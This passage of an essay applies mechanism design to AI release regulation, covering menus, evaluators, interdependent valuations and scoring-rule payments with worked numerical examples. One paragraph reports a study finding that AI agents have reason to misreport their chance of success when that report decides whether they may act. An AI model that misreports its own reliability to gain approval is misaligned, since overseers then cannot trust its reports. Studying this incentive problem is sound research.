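The proof assumed that risk doesn't affect the developer's valuation. In practice, the company would probably lose customers and reputation in a disaster. Suppose it would lose 10,000, on top of the public's 50,000. For the developer of the safer model, full release is then worth 360 and restricted release 146, a difference of 214. For the riskier model, the values are 300 and 140, a difference of 160. If full release costs 190 more than restricted release, the safer model gets full release and the riskier one doesn't, which is still what the regulator wants.

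Jehiel and Moldovanu give a general condition for this to work when each participant's private information is a single number. Ranking the outcomes by that number's effect on the participant's own payoff must give the same order as ranking them by its effect on society's total. Risk meets this condition because it lowers both amounts most under full release, less under restricted release, and not at all without release.

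The regulator also rarely knows the business value of a release. Suppose full release of a riskier model brings in 300 more than restricted release, rather than the earlier 250, before the company counts its own possible losses. After subtracting 90 for those losses, the developer will pay up to 210 extra for full release. It buys full release at an extra 190, although this adds 540 to the total expected loss. If full release of a safer model brings in only 220 more, and its developer will pay up to 184 extra, that developer settles for restricted release, although full release would add only 216 to the total expected loss. No single price difference corrects both choices, because it would have to be at least 210 to keep the first developer from full release and at most 184 to let the second choose it.

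Both errors occur because the developer counts a disaster as a loss of 10,000 and the regulator counts it as a loss of 60,000. *Efficient Allocation with Informational Externalities* describes a similar case, the sale of an oil field, in which a firm privately knows both how much oil there is and how solid the soil is.

A menu can achieve less when the company's own loss from a disaster is smaller. If a disaster cost it only 1,000, the two developers in the original example would differ by only about 5 in the most they would pay for the upgrade, and any larger uncertainty about business value would hide that difference. A menu can also fail if some models are riskier because they are more capable. Full release may then be worth more to the riskier model's developer, in which case any price low enough for the safer model's developer would attract the riskier one's too.

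*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models companies that decide how much to spend on checking their AI agents. Their spending depends on how much unchecked risk affects their profits through liability, insurance or reputation, and it falls towards the minimum as that effect approaches zero.

Evidence from finance suggests that reputation gives firms little exposure to the harm they do to third parties. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) studied the share prices of firms penalised by British regulators. Each penalty was disclosed in full in a single public announcement, which made it easier to separate reputational losses from the fine. Those losses were nearly nine times the fines, but they followed misconduct that hurt customers or investors, not third parties. In the 2011 version of the paper, news of a fine for harming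 third parties had, if anything, a weakly positive effect on the share price. A $50 billion disaster is very different from a financial regulator's fine and would surely hurt the company that caused it. Still, a developer is more likely to worry about a model that leaks its customers' data than about one that helps a stranger attack people who have never used it.

### Asking people with no stake

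The prices a developer faces can depend on other people's reports, though not on its own. Suppose an independent evaluator knows the risk and doesn't care what the regulator decides. If the evaluator reports a safer model, the regulator charges 200 for full release and 20 for restricted release, and the developer chooses full release. If the evaluator reports a riskier model, the prices rise to 500 and 50, and the developer chooses restricted release. The regulator gets the decision it prefers in both cases, as long as the evaluator's fee doesn't depend on the report.

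An example by Carbajal and colleagues has the same structure. One participant holds an extra piece of information and has no reason to lie about it, because it is indifferent between the two outcomes. That information determines whether the mechanism gives the second participant its preferred outcome however slight the preference, or only if it prefers that outcome by more than 1.

The evaluator has no reason to tell the truth either, or to work hard at finding it. The developer of a riskier model would keep 200 after a false report and 100 after an honest one, so it would pay the evaluator up to 100 for a false report. An evaluator that hopes for more work from the same developer might give one without a bribe. Rivals may know a good deal about a model's dangers, but they gain when the regulator restricts it, so they have a reason to exaggerate.

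An evaluator with imperfect information can still be useful if the regulator compares its report with the developer's. Suppose the evaluator clears 80% of safer models and 40% of riskier ones. A developer that claims to have a safer model gets full release without charge, but it also takes a bet in which it receives 125 if the evaluator agrees and pays 500 if not. The bet is worth zero on average to an honest developer with a safer model. It costs the developer of a riskier model 250 on average, which cancels the gain from lying.

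These report-only payments get the developer to reveal private risk because the evaluator's information is correlated with the developer's. They aren't truthful in the sense defined earlier, since a developer that knew the evaluator would clear its model would claim the model was safe whether or not it was. Jehiel and Moldovanu, who trace the idea to Crémer and McLean, object that such mechanisms are unintuitive and may require payments that grow without limit as the correlation weakens. If evaluators cleared 60% of safer models and 55% of riskier ones, the same kind of bet would have to pay the developer 2,000 if its model was cleared and charge it 3,000 if not.

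### Menus of regulatory tracks

In *The Economics of Regulating AI* (*Wall Street Journal*, March 2026), the Harvard economist Roland Fryer proposes letting companies choose between two regulatory tracks. He starts from the same problem of hidden information and argues that current rules can do harm. Some companies he works with have dropped hiring algorithms that were better than people alone at choosing on merit, because they judged the legal risk too great. On the first track, a company opens itself fully to a certified auditor and in return faces lighter requirements. On the second, it keeps its secrets but is strictly liable for the harm it causes. Safer companies are meant to choose the first track and riskier ones the second, so that the regulator can infer a company's risk from its choice.

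Economists have long used menus in this way. In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, Baron and Myerson (1982) let the price a monopolist may charge and the subsidy it receives depend on the costs it reports. In a simple version with invented numbers, a regulator offers a firm either 75 for making ten units or 33 for making four. If each unit costs the firm 5, it earns 25 from the large contract and 13 from the small one. If each unit costs 8, it loses 5 on the large contract and earns 1 on the small one. Firms with different costs choose different contracts because each bears its own costs. A developer does not bear the danger to the public in that way, so tracks that differ only in fees and paperwork would lead safer and riskier developers to make the same choice.

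The sorting works only if moving from the liability track to the audit track is worth more to the safer developer than to the riskier one. Liability on its own makes the move worth more to the riskier developer. Suppose the audit track allows full release for 10 in compliance costs, and the liability track makes a developer pay for all the harm that occurs. With the safer model, a developer keeps 390 on the audit track and an average of 200 on the liability track, so the audit track is worth 190 more. With the riskier model, a developer keeps only 100 on the liability track, by choosing restricted release. If the auditor notices nothing, the audit track is worth 290 more to the riskier developer, so it gains by posing as a safe one.

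The audit has to reverse this by costing the riskier developer at least 290 on average, for example through a penalty of 580 and a 50% chance of detection. If the auditor is as likely to fail a safe model as a dangerous one, no penalty will separate the two. A track that costs a dangerous company no more than a safe one will attract both. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists this problem, adverse selection, among the challenges for voluntary schemes such as the American chemical industry's Responsible Care.

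If developers could pay for all the harm they caused, the liability track would be enough. The developer of the safer model would choose full release, the developer of the riskier model would choose restricted release, and neither would have to report anything. The audit track is useful mainly where a company's assets are too small to cover the harm it could cause.

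## Check the theorem's assumptions against real AI developers

Roberts' theorem assumes at least three outcomes, unrestricted valuations and quasi-linear preferences. It also assumes that a developer's valuation doesn't depend on what its rivals know. Each of these assumptions can fail for real AI developers, and depending on which one fails, the regulator may have more rules to choose from or almost none.

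### Approve or refuse

The American bills described earlier would let the government block a release. A regulator with only that power chooses between two outcomes, approval and refusal, so Roberts' conclusion doesn't follow.

With two outcomes, the only relevant part of a developer's valuation is how much more it values approval than refusal. Carbajal and colleagues show that a rule is implementable exactly when each developer faces a cutoff set by the other developers' reports. The rule approves if this difference is above the cutoff and refuses if it is below. The regulator charges the cutoff for approval and nothing for refusal, so a developer wants approval at that price only when a truthful report would get it. If the cutoff is infinite, the developer can't affect the decision.

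This condition allows the border between approval and refusal to be curved. For example, a regulator might accept a gain for A only if it is greater than the square of B's loss. This rule produced a cycle with three outcomes, but it works with two. Suppose approving A's model would bring a gain of 9 to A and a loss of 2 to B. Since 9 is more than 4, the regulator approves and charges A 4. B could block the approval by paying 3, the square root of A's gain, but that is more than the loss it would avoid. If B stood to lose 4 instead, it would pay 3 to block the approval, and A would have to pay 16 for something worth 9.

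In *Mechanism design with two alternatives in quasi-linear environments*, Marchant and Mishra (2015) give a similar example that cubes one participant's lead and adds the other's. They also look for a formula to replace Roberts'. If every developer can swing the decision whatever the others report, and the possible leads form an unbroken range, then a rule is implementable if and only if it maximises a sum of *generalised utilities*. A developer's generalised utility may depend on everyone's reports, but its lead for approval must rise with the developer's own lead and never fall when another developer's lead rises.

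This is much looser than Roberts' formula. In the proof, a developer's generalised utility for approval is its lead minus its cutoff. If A gains 9 and has a cutoff of 4, its utility is 9 − 4 = 5. If B loses 2 and has a cutoff of −3, its utility is −2 + 3 = 1. Under this construction, no two developers ever have utilities of opposite sign, so adding the utilities gives the same decision as the cutoffs alone.

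Marchant and Mishra show that if valuations have no upper limit, every implementable rule that also satisfies a condition called *independence* is an affine maximiser. Roughly, independence means that one can tell which of two sets of values for approval supports approval more strongly without looking at the values for refusal. A third outcome has a similar effect in Roberts' theorem, because it forces the comparisons between pairs of outcomes to be consistent with each other.

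So a yes-or-no regulator gains more ways to trade one developer's interests against another's. It could hold a majority vote among the developers, without payments. But it gains nothing when it faces a single developer, because the mechanism is then a single fee for approval. It also gives up restricted release, which was the regulator's best choice in the running example when it had no usable reports and the models were split evenly between the two kinds.

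### When wider release is always worth more

A developer will rarely prefer no release to full release. If the regulator can rule out valuations with that preference, it has fewer possible lies to guard against, and more rules may become implementable.

The basic test in these cases is *weak monotonicity*, the condition that the rule protecting the worst-off firm violated. If one developer's report changes and the outcome moves from *x* to *y*, the amount by which that developer reports valuing *x* over *y* must not have increased. Passing the test isn't always enough, because it compares reports two at a time, and three or more comparisons together can still rule out every set of prices. Mishra and Sen mention results showing that the test is sufficient in auction settings when there are finitely many outcomes and the set of possible valuations is convex (any mixture of two possible valuations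 is also possible). Valuations that rise with wider release form a convex set. A regulator in that position can apply the test instead of searching for payments.

The gain is easiest to see when a single number determines a developer's whole valuation. Suppose the regulator sets one release standard for two developers, A and B. Restricted release would let each reach 1 million customers, and full release 3 million. The regulator knows everything except how much each developer earns per customer. Weak monotonicity then requires only that higher earnings per customer for either developer never lead to a narrower release.

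The regulator doesn't want one company's profits to carry the decision. It therefore allows full release only if both developers earn at least $100 per customer. If they don't, it allows restricted release as long as both earn at least $40. Otherwise it allows no release. When B reports $150, A faces these prices, in millions of dollars:

| A's earnings per customer | No release (price 0) | Restricted release (price 40) | Full release (price 240) |
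|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | **0** | −10 | −150 |
| $70 | 0 | **30** | −30 |
| $120 | 0 | 80 | **120** |

Each cell shows what A would keep, and the rule selects the outcome with the highest value in each row. The price of restricted release is the $40 cutoff times 1 million customers. Full release costs a further $100 for each of the 2 million extra customers. If B reports $60, full release is no longer on A's menu, and the other prices stay the same.

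This truthful rule is not an affine maximiser. While B earns $60 per customer, A can't get full release even if it earns $10,000 per customer. If A had any weight in a weighted sum, a large enough value would outweigh B's. If A had no weight, its report could only break ties, but A can change the decision to no release by reporting $30.

Regulators also decide several things at once, such as how widely a company may release a model and how securely it must store the model's weights. If a developer's value for a package is the sum of its values for the parts, its valuation is again restricted. Mishra, Nath and Roy (2017), in *Separability and decomposition in mechanism design with transfers*, study this case with at least three options for each part. They require the rule to be *unanimous*, meaning that it picks a package whenever every participant likes that package best. Under this condition,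 every implementable rule maximises a weighted sum of participants' values within each part, and the weights can differ between parts. A small firm's dollars could count double in the release decision but only once in the security decision, which a single affine maximiser over whole packages doesn't allow.

But an AI regulator is unlikely to accept unanimity. If every developer's favourite package were full release with light security, unanimity would require the regulator to allow it, whatever the danger to the public. Without unanimity, the regulator can attach constants to whole packages, which links the decisions. In an example from Mishra and colleagues, raising one participant's value for an option in the second part by 0.1 changes the choice in the first part too. A regulator that considers full release dangerous only when security is weak would want such a link.

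### When valuations have an upper limit

No release is worth an infinite amount, and a regulator could reasonably disbelieve a figure larger than the whole AI market. The proof of Roberts' theorem relied on valuations without limits, and an example in Mishra and Sen's paper shows what can happen when valuations are limited.

In the rescaled example, two developers, A and B, each value three outcomes, *x*, *y* and *z*, between 0 and 100. The regulator adds up the two values for each outcome, subtracts 150 from the total for *x*, and picks the outcome with the highest total. But if A prefers *z* to *y* by at least 50 and B prefers *y* to *z* by at least 50, it picks *z* regardless of the totals. Suppose A values *y* at 10 and *z* at 70, while B values *y* at 95 and *z* at 5. The regulator picks *z*, even though the total is 105 for *y* and 75 for *z*.

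Suitable payments exist. If B prefers *y* by at least 50, A can get *z* by paying 50 more than it would pay for *y*, which is worthwhile when A prefers *z* by 60. B pays nothing, because once A prefers *z* by 60, no report from B can change the decision.

The exception bends the border between *y* and *z*, which Roberts' theorem rules out. The bend is possible here because *x* can't win in these cases. For *x* to beat *z*, the developers' combined lead for *x* would have to be at least 150. But A values *z* at 50 or more, so its lead for *x* is below 50, and B's lead can't reach 100. That leaves only *y* and *z* as possible outcomes, and with only two outcomes a border can bend. Without an upper limit on values, a developer could always report a value for *x* high enough to bring it back into contention.

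Mishra and Sen's main theorem adds the assumption that the rule is *neutral*, meaning that it treats all outcomes alike. If each developer's value for every outcome can lie anywhere in the same open interval, then every neutral, implementable rule maximises a weighted sum of valuations. The rule in the example isn't neutral, because it handicaps *x*.

The harm-weighted objective isn't neutral either, because it subtracts a different amount of expected harm from each outcome. A regulator that treated full release and no release alike would be ignoring the harm. Carbajal and colleagues note more generally that neutrality fails whenever the objective includes society's own values. The theorem also assumes that a developer could swap its values for any two outcomes, which is impossible if wider release is always worth more to the developer.

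An AI regulator therefore has no complete list of the rules it can use when valuations are bounded. It can still use any affine maximiser, because the proof that the usual payments make truthful reporting optimal does not assume unbounded valuations. The extra rules add little, and the one in the example is too odd to be useful.

None of the additional freedom described so far helps a regulator discover private risk from reports and payments based only on those reports, because developers with the same valuation still face the same prices and make the same choice. A restriction on valuations could help only if it ensured that developers with different risks had different valuations, as can happen when a disaster would also hurt the developer.

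### When a dollar doesn't always cost a dollar

A start-up that has to borrow to pay a licence fee doesn't have quasi-linear preferences, because the last dollar of a large fee costs it more than the first. Suppose it values full release at 160 and restricted release at 80. It has 100 in cash, and each dollar it borrows beyond that costs it two. If restricted release is free, the start-up would pay up to 80 for full release. If restricted release costs 60, it would pay up to 120 for full release, so the extra amount it would pay for full release falls from 80 to 60.

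Ma and colleagues show that this change in the difference, from 80 to 60, causes the trouble. They call preferences *parallel* if the extra amount a developer would pay for one outcome over another stays the same however much it has to pay for the other. Quasi-linear preferences are parallel, and so are some others. For instance, a company's preferences can be parallel even if it cares less about money the better off it is overall, as long as it makes no difference which outcome made it well off.

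When all preferences are parallel, a version of Roberts' theorem still holds. It replaces a developer's valuation with its *willingness to pay*, the most it would pay for an outcome rather than get its least favourite outcome for free. This version applies to mechanisms that never pay developers and never leave an honest developer worse off than if it got its least favourite outcome for free. Every such mechanism chooses the outcome that maximises a weighted sum of the developers' willingness to pay, plus a constant for that outcome.

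If some preferences might not be parallel, almost no truthful mechanisms are left. Ma and colleagues consider a setting with at least three outcomes, where every quasi-linear preference is possible and all the developers, or all but one, might also have at least one kind of preference that isn't parallel. They prove that the only deterministic, truthful mechanisms that meet the same two conditions and can reach every outcome are fixed-price dictatorships, in which only one developer influences the outcome.

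To see why, suppose the rule gives equal weight to the start-up and to a rival, A, whose report currently sets the start-up's prices at 70 for full release and 0 for the other two outcomes. The start-up prefers full release, which leaves it with 90 instead of 80. Now suppose A's value for no release rises by 60. The start-up's prices for full and restricted release both rise by 60, and it switches to restricted release, which leaves it with 20 instead of 0. But A's own menu hasn't changed, because the start-up's report hasn't, and A still has the same preference between full and restricted release. No menu for A can fit both of the start-up's choices unless A is exactly indifferent between the two, and a slight change in A's values would end that indifference. The conflict disappears only if the rule ignores one of the two developers.

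Allowing the regulator to subsidise developers doesn't help much. Ma and colleagues also consider developers for whom a dollar of payment can have either of two costs, depending on the outcome. If every combination of costs and valuations is possible, every deterministic, truthful mechanism that can reach every outcome is a fixed-price dictatorship, even without the two extra conditions. This holds however close together the two costs are, and even if the regulator knows them.

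The regulator has two ways to avoid this problem, both unattractive. It could restrict itself to approval and refusal, because all the preferences that Ma and colleagues consider are parallel when there are only two outcomes. Or, if it is sure that at least two developers have parallel preferences, it could give weight to those developers alone. In practice they would be the richest companies, so the start-ups with the tightest budgets would have no influence. If the regulator keeps fees well below any developer's cash reserves, preferences may be close enough to quasi-linear for the problem not to matter, though the theorem doesn't cover approximately quasi-linear preferences.

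Ma and colleagues assume that a higher payment always makes a developer worse off, but a company that has already lost everything is no worse off if it owes more. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover bankruptcy, and limited liability mainly affects penalties.

### When one company's disaster hurts the others

A disaster caused by one company's model would probably damage the whole industry through lost customers and harsher laws. The value of an outcome to developer B therefore depends partly on how dangerous developer A's model is, which A knows more about than B does. Economists call such valuations *interdependent*.

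The standard of truthfulness has to change slightly. If A lies about its model, B may not know which outcome it prefers, so requiring honesty to be best for B whatever A reports is too strict. The usual replacement, *ex post* implementation, requires honesty to be best for each developer whatever the others know, as long as the others report honestly.

Even this standard is too demanding in most cases. *The Limits of ex post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) considers participants who each know at least two separate facts, such as the profit from a release and its risk. It proves that for generic interdependent valuations (roughly, all but a few special cases), the only deterministic rules that can be implemented in this sense are constant, so the regulator would have to make the same decision whatever the developers reported. The earlier result by Jehiel and Moldovanu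 excluded only the rule that always picks the best overall outcome, though under a weaker standard of honesty.

The difficulty arises at the border where a rule switches between two outcomes. With B's information held fixed, A must be indifferent between the outcomes everywhere on the border, which determines the border's shape across A's possible combinations of profit and risk. B must also be indifferent there, which determines the border's shape across B's combinations. With interdependent valuations, A's information changes the shape that B's indifference requires, and vice versa. These requirements are almost never compatible, and only a constant rule avoids them, because it has no border.

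"Generic" leaves out some special cases. In one, the danger of A's model lowers B's value for full release by a fixed amount, regardless of what B knows. The regulator can then lower B's price for full release by the same amount, so B's choice doesn't change. An affine maximiser will work again, but only on the part of each valuation that comes from the developer's own information, so it still can't make the decision depend on the risk A's model poses to B.

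The impossibility theorem also assumes that at least two participants care about the choice between any two outcomes. Bikhchandani (2006), in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods*, notes that an ordinary auction violates this assumption, because a losing bidder doesn't care whether a rival wins or nobody does. He constructs a truthful mechanism for selling a single object when bidders' information affects each other's valuations, but the seller keeps the object when the two highest valuations are close together. A regulator could use a similar mechanism to award a single contract to run an AI system, if the losers didn't care who won. It couldn't rely on such a mechanism to decide on the release of dangerous models, because a disaster would affect every company in the industry.

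An earlier result that McLean and Postlewaite (2015) report in *A Dynamic Non-direct Implementation Mechanism for Interdependent Value Problems* is unlikely to help either. They found that small changes to the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments restore honesty when each participant is "informationally small", meaning that its information adds little to what the others collectively know. A company that has tested its own unreleased model for months is not informationally small.

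### Paying after the results are in

All these impossibility results assume that payments are final before anyone sees what happens. *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2004) drops this assumption. Its mechanism has two stages. First, the participants report their information and the planner chooses the outcome with the highest total value. After participants have seen what the outcome was worth to them, they report that too, and the planner then settles the payments. Each participant receives the gains that the others report, or pays for their losses, with an adjustment that its own reports can't affect.

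Suppose a disaster caused by A's model would cost B 30,000 in lost business. A's profits and the chances of disaster are the same as in the running example, and for the moment only the two companies count:

| | Full release | Restricted release |
|---|---|---|
| A's profit, either model | 400 | 150 |
| B's expected loss, safer model | 120 | 12 |
| Total, safer model | **280** | 138 |
| B's expected loss, riskier model | 300 | 30 |
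| Total, riskier model | 100 | **120** |

With report-only payments, A would make the same choice whichever model it had. In Mezzetti's mechanism, A pays whatever B later reports having lost, so A's own interest matches the total, which depends on the risk. If A has the riskier model, it expects to keep 100 after full release and 120 after restricted release, so it has no reason to claim that the model is safer. If A has the safer model, it prefers full release.

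The two-stage mechanism has weaknesses. B's report of its loss doesn't affect B's own payment, so B has no reason to lie but also no reason to be accurate. If B would enjoy seeing a rival pay more, it might well exaggerate. A might be unable to pay 30,000, and companies might refuse to take part. Kunimoto and Zhang (2020), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values*, study a simple example of trade between a buyer and a seller in which the mechanism is truthful and efficient but never guarantees that both sides will want to participate. A regulator can avoid that problem if it can make participation a condition of doing business.

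The mechanism also leaves out the public, which makes no reports at either stage. The regulator would have to observe the public's losses itself to charge A for them as well as for B's.

| Assumption | Likely failure in AI regulation | Consequence for the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| At least three outcomes | The law allows only approval or refusal | More room: any rule that gives each developer a cutoff is implementable. Private risk stays hidden. |
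| Any pattern of valuations is possible | Wider release is always worth more | More room: when one number determines each valuation, a rule need only avoid narrowing release as that number rises. Private risk stays hidden. |
| Valuations have no upper limit | The market for AI is finite | Slightly more room, but no complete list of rules for an objective that counts harm. Private risk stays hidden. |
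| Preferences are quasi-linear | Start-ups must borrow to pay large fees | Far less room: with three or more outcomes, often only a fixed-price dictatorship. |
| Valuations don't depend on what rivals know | One company's disaster hurts the whole industry | Almost no room with report-only payments: generically, only constant rules. Payments made after the results are known can avoid this. |

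## Make payments depend on the harm that occurs

Mezzetti's two-stage mechanism leaves out harm to the public. A regulator that can directly observe whether a disaster has happened can account for this harm through *contingent payments*, which depend on an observed event as well as on the reports and the decision. The most relevant theory of such payments comes from a study of discount coupons.

### The market for daily deals

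*Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (Cai, Mahdian and colleagues, 2013) studies platforms such as Groupon, which send subscribers discount offers from merchants. A platform that sends poor deals will lose subscribers, so it cares how attractive each coupon is. The merchant usually knows this better than the platform, because a coupon's appeal depends on competitors' prices, the fine print and other factors. A search advertising platform can show an advert many times and measure how often people click on it. A deals platform can't learn this way, because it has to choose the day's coupons in the morning and send them to everyone at once. A merchant's last coupon is also a poor guide to the next one if the terms have changed.

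In the simplest version of the model, several merchants compete to show one coupon to one consumer. Merchant *i* privately knows *v*ᵢ, the most it would pay to be chosen, and *p*ᵢ, the probability that the consumer will buy. From here on, *p* is a probability, not a payment. The value and the probability can be related in any way. For example, a merchant that gains *a* from the publicity and a further *c* from a sale has a value of *a* + *pc*.

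The platform wants to choose the merchant with the highest *v*ᵢ + *g*(*p*ᵢ), where *g* measures the consumer's benefit. It asks each merchant for *v*ᵢ and *p*ᵢ, chooses a winner, sees whether the consumer buys, and then settles the payments. Without the last two steps, every merchant would exaggerate its coupon's appeal.

An AI developer is in a similar position, except that the later event is bad for the third party instead of good.

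### How the question differs from Roberts'

Cai and colleagues do not cite Roberts, and neither result is a special case of the other.

| | Roberts' theorem | Daily-deals theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Value of each outcome | Value of each outcome, and the chances of later events |
| Payments depend on | Reports and decision | Reports, decision and a later event |
| Weights on participants' values | Any that are not negative | Equal |
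| Third parties' welfare | Constants set in advance | A function *g* of the reported chances |
| Question | Which decision rules are implementable? | Which functions *g* are implementable? |
| Answer | Affine maximisers | Those that are convex in each participant's chances |

Cai and colleagues consider only rules that add up the participants' values with equal weight and then add *g*. They leave open how *g* may depend on information that only the participants have, which Roberts' setting does not include.

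### Paying for an honest forecast

The mechanism relies on a method for paying forecasters. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, and a client offers to pay 100 times the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happens. An honest forecast earns 70 if it rains and 30 if it doesn't, or 58 on average. A forecast of 100% earns 100 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't, or 70 on average, so the forecaster exaggerates.

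A *scoring rule* pays *S*(*r*, 1) if the event happens and *S*(*r*, 0) if it doesn't, where *r* is the reported probability. It is *proper* if an honest report gives the highest expected payment, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives less. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the general theory to work by McCarthy in 1956 and Savage in 1971, with early uses in meteorology, economics and psychology.

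Any convex function *g*, meaning one whose graph never bends downwards, produces a proper scoring rule. Write *g*′(*r*) for the slope of *g* at *r*, and set

*S*(*r*, 1) = *g*(*r*) + (1 − *r*)*g*′(*r*) and *S*(*r*, 0) = *g*(*r*) − *r* *g*′(*r*).

If the true probability is *p*, the forecaster expects *p* times the first payment plus 1 − *p* times the second, which simplifies to

*g*(*r*) + (*p* − *r*)*g*′(*r*).

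This is the height at *p* of the straight line that touches the graph of *g* at *r*. Because *g* is convex, the line never rises above the graph, so the forecaster can expect at most *g*(*p*), which an honest report, *r* = *p*, earns on average. If *g* is strictly convex, meaning that its graph has no straight stretches, each line touches the graph at only one point, so any other report earns less on average. At a corner, where the slope isn't unique, the rule can use any line that touches the graph there without crossing it.

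In effect, the forecaster chooses a line whose height at 0 is the payment they receive if the event doesn't happen, and whose height at 1 is the payment they receive if it does. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) show in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event has this form.

### A forecaster with a stake in the decision

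Scoring rules elicit honest forecasts when the forecaster doesn't care what the client does with them. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor choosing between the town park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. If the weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, an ordinary scoring rule may not stop the forecaster from exaggerating the chance of rain.

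The developer in the running example has a much larger stake, since full release is worth 250 more to it than restricted release (in millions of dollars, as before). The regulator could ask it for the probability that an outside team will break the model's safeguards, and will learn whether the team succeeds whichever release it allows. The true probability is 1% for the riskier model and 0.4% for the safer one, and a developer that reports 0.4% gets full release. The regulator fines the developer a fixed sum multiplied by the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the team succeeds and 0 if it fails. This is the Brier score, a standard strictly proper rule, used as a penalty. A developer with the riskier model that reports 0.4% instead of 1% raises its average fine by only 0.006² times the fixed sum, so that sum would have to be about $7 trillion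 to outweigh the gain of 250.

Boutilier proposes paying the expert compensation that offsets its interest in the decision, so that the two together act as a proper scoring rule. The regulator could charge 250 more for full release than for restricted release. The developer would then have no stake in the decision, and even a modest Brier penalty would make honesty strictly best. With a fixed sum of $25 billion, however, the lie costs only 0.9 on average. If full release were really worth 251 more to the developer, it would gain 1 by lying and lose 0.9, so the regulator would have to know the company's business interest to within $900,000. Boutilier shows more generally that a decision maker who is unsure of the expert's interest can't guarantee honesty, but can limit how much the expert gains by lying and how far its report strays from its actual belief.

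Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, find the same conflict when an AI agent reports its chance of success and the report determines whether it may act. The approval rule that is best for the principal gives agents a reason to misreport, unless approval is worth so much that every agent would lose little by comparison from a false report. In their model, every honest mechanism in which agents report directly combines a proper score with a charge for approval equal to what approval is worth to the agent. The principal can also accept inflated reports and raise the threshold for approval until only the agents it wants to approve find it worthwhile to report that high. But to set either the charge or the threshold, it must know how much the agent values approval.

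Merchants also have a stake in the platform's decision, and the platform doesn't know how large that stake is. Cai and colleagues' mechanism elicits the size of the stake and the forecast together.

### The coupon auction

Call *v* + *g*(*p*) a merchant's score. The auction for a single coupon works as follows:

1. Each merchant reports its value and its probability of a sale.
2. The merchant with the highest reported score wins.
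3. The winner pays the second-highest score, minus *S*(*r*, 1) if the consumer buys or *S*(*r*, 0) if not. Here *r* is the probability that the winner reported, and *S* is the proper scoring rule built from *g*.
4. The losers pay nothing.

Suppose the platform counts each purchase as a benefit of 400 cents to the consumer, so *g*(*p*) = 400*p*. The formulas then give *S*(*r*, 1) = 400 and *S*(*r*, 0) = 0. A bakery values the slot at 30 cents per consumer and has a 10% chance of a sale, so its score is 30 + 40 = 70. A spa values the slot at 50 cents and has a 2% chance of a sale, so its score is 50 + 8 = 58. The bakery wins, and it pays 58 cents if the consumer doesn't buy and receives 342 cents if the consumer does. On average it pays 18 cents for a slot it values at 30, a gain of 12 cents.

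If the spa claimed a 10% chance, its score would rise to 90 and it would win. It would then owe 70 cents, minus 400 cents if the consumer bought. Because the consumer buys only 2% of the time, the spa would pay 62 cents on average for a slot worth 50 cents.

The proof of truthfulness combines the argument for the second-price auction with the one for scoring rules. Let *h* be the highest score among the other merchants. A merchant that reports honestly and wins expects to keep *v* + *g*(*p*) − *h*, which can't be negative because its score was at least *h*. If it loses, it keeps nothing. A merchant that lies and loses also keeps nothing, so it hasn't gained. If it lies and wins, its expected score payment is at most *g*(*p*), because *S* is proper, so it expects to keep at most *v* + *g*(*p*) − *h*. With an honest report, it would have expected to keep that amount if positive and nothing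 otherwise, so lying can't increase what it expects to keep.

### More outcomes and more participants

The general mechanism allows any finite list of outcomes. For each outcome *a*, developer *i* reports its value *v*ᵢ(*a*) and the probabilities *p*ᵢ(*a*) of the events that might follow. Each outcome can have its own function *g*ₐ, which may depend on every developer's probabilities. The regulator chooses the outcome with the highest total

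*W*(*a*) = *v*₁(*a*) + … + *v*ₙ(*a*) + *g*ₐ(*p*₁(*a*), …, *p*ₙ(*a*)).

Each *g*ₐ must be *component-wise convex*, which means that when the other developers' reports are held fixed, it is convex in developer *i*'s probabilities. It then gives a proper scoring rule for developer *i*, which the regulator uses to score the developer's report after seeing what happened. Let *W*₋ᵢ be the highest total the regulator could have reached without developer *i*. The developer pays *W*₋ᵢ minus the other developers' values for the chosen outcome and minus its own score.

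This is a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment with a forecast score added. If developer *i* reports honestly and the regulator chooses *a*, the developer's expected score is *g*ₐ. Its own value, the others' values and the score add up to *W*(*a*), so its expected payoff is *W*(*a*) − *W*₋ᵢ. If it lies and the regulator chooses *b* instead, its expected payoff is at most *W*(*b*) − *W*₋ᵢ, because a dishonest forecast can't have a higher expected score than an honest one. Here *W*(*b*) is calculated from the developer's true values and probabilities. The regulator chose *a* under honest reporting because *W*(*a*) was at least as high as *W*(*b*), so the developer can't expect to gain by lying.

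Suppose developers A and B both want to connect their models to a payment network. Permission is worth 300 to A and 400 to B. A's model has a 10% chance of crashing the network and B's has a 20% chance, independently. A crash costs the public 1,000, whether one model fails or both do.

| Connected | Developers' value | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 700 | 280 | **420** |
| A only | 300 | 100 | 200 |
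| B only | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The regulator connects both models to the network. The formula makes A pay 800 if its model fails and nothing otherwise. A doesn't pay the full 1,000 because there was a 20% chance that B's model would have crashed the network anyway. B pays 900 if its model fails. To charge them, the regulator has to find out which model failed. If only A's model fails, A pays 200 less than the public loses, and if both fail, the companies together pay 700 more.

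Cai and colleagues also state that an honest participant's expected payoff is never below zero. They assert this without an argument in their proof for the general mechanism, and it can be false when one company's release hurts another. Suppose B's release is worth 10 to B and costs A 3 in lost sales. The regulator allows the release, and A loses 3 even though it makes no payment and honesty is still its best choice.

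### A menu of contracts

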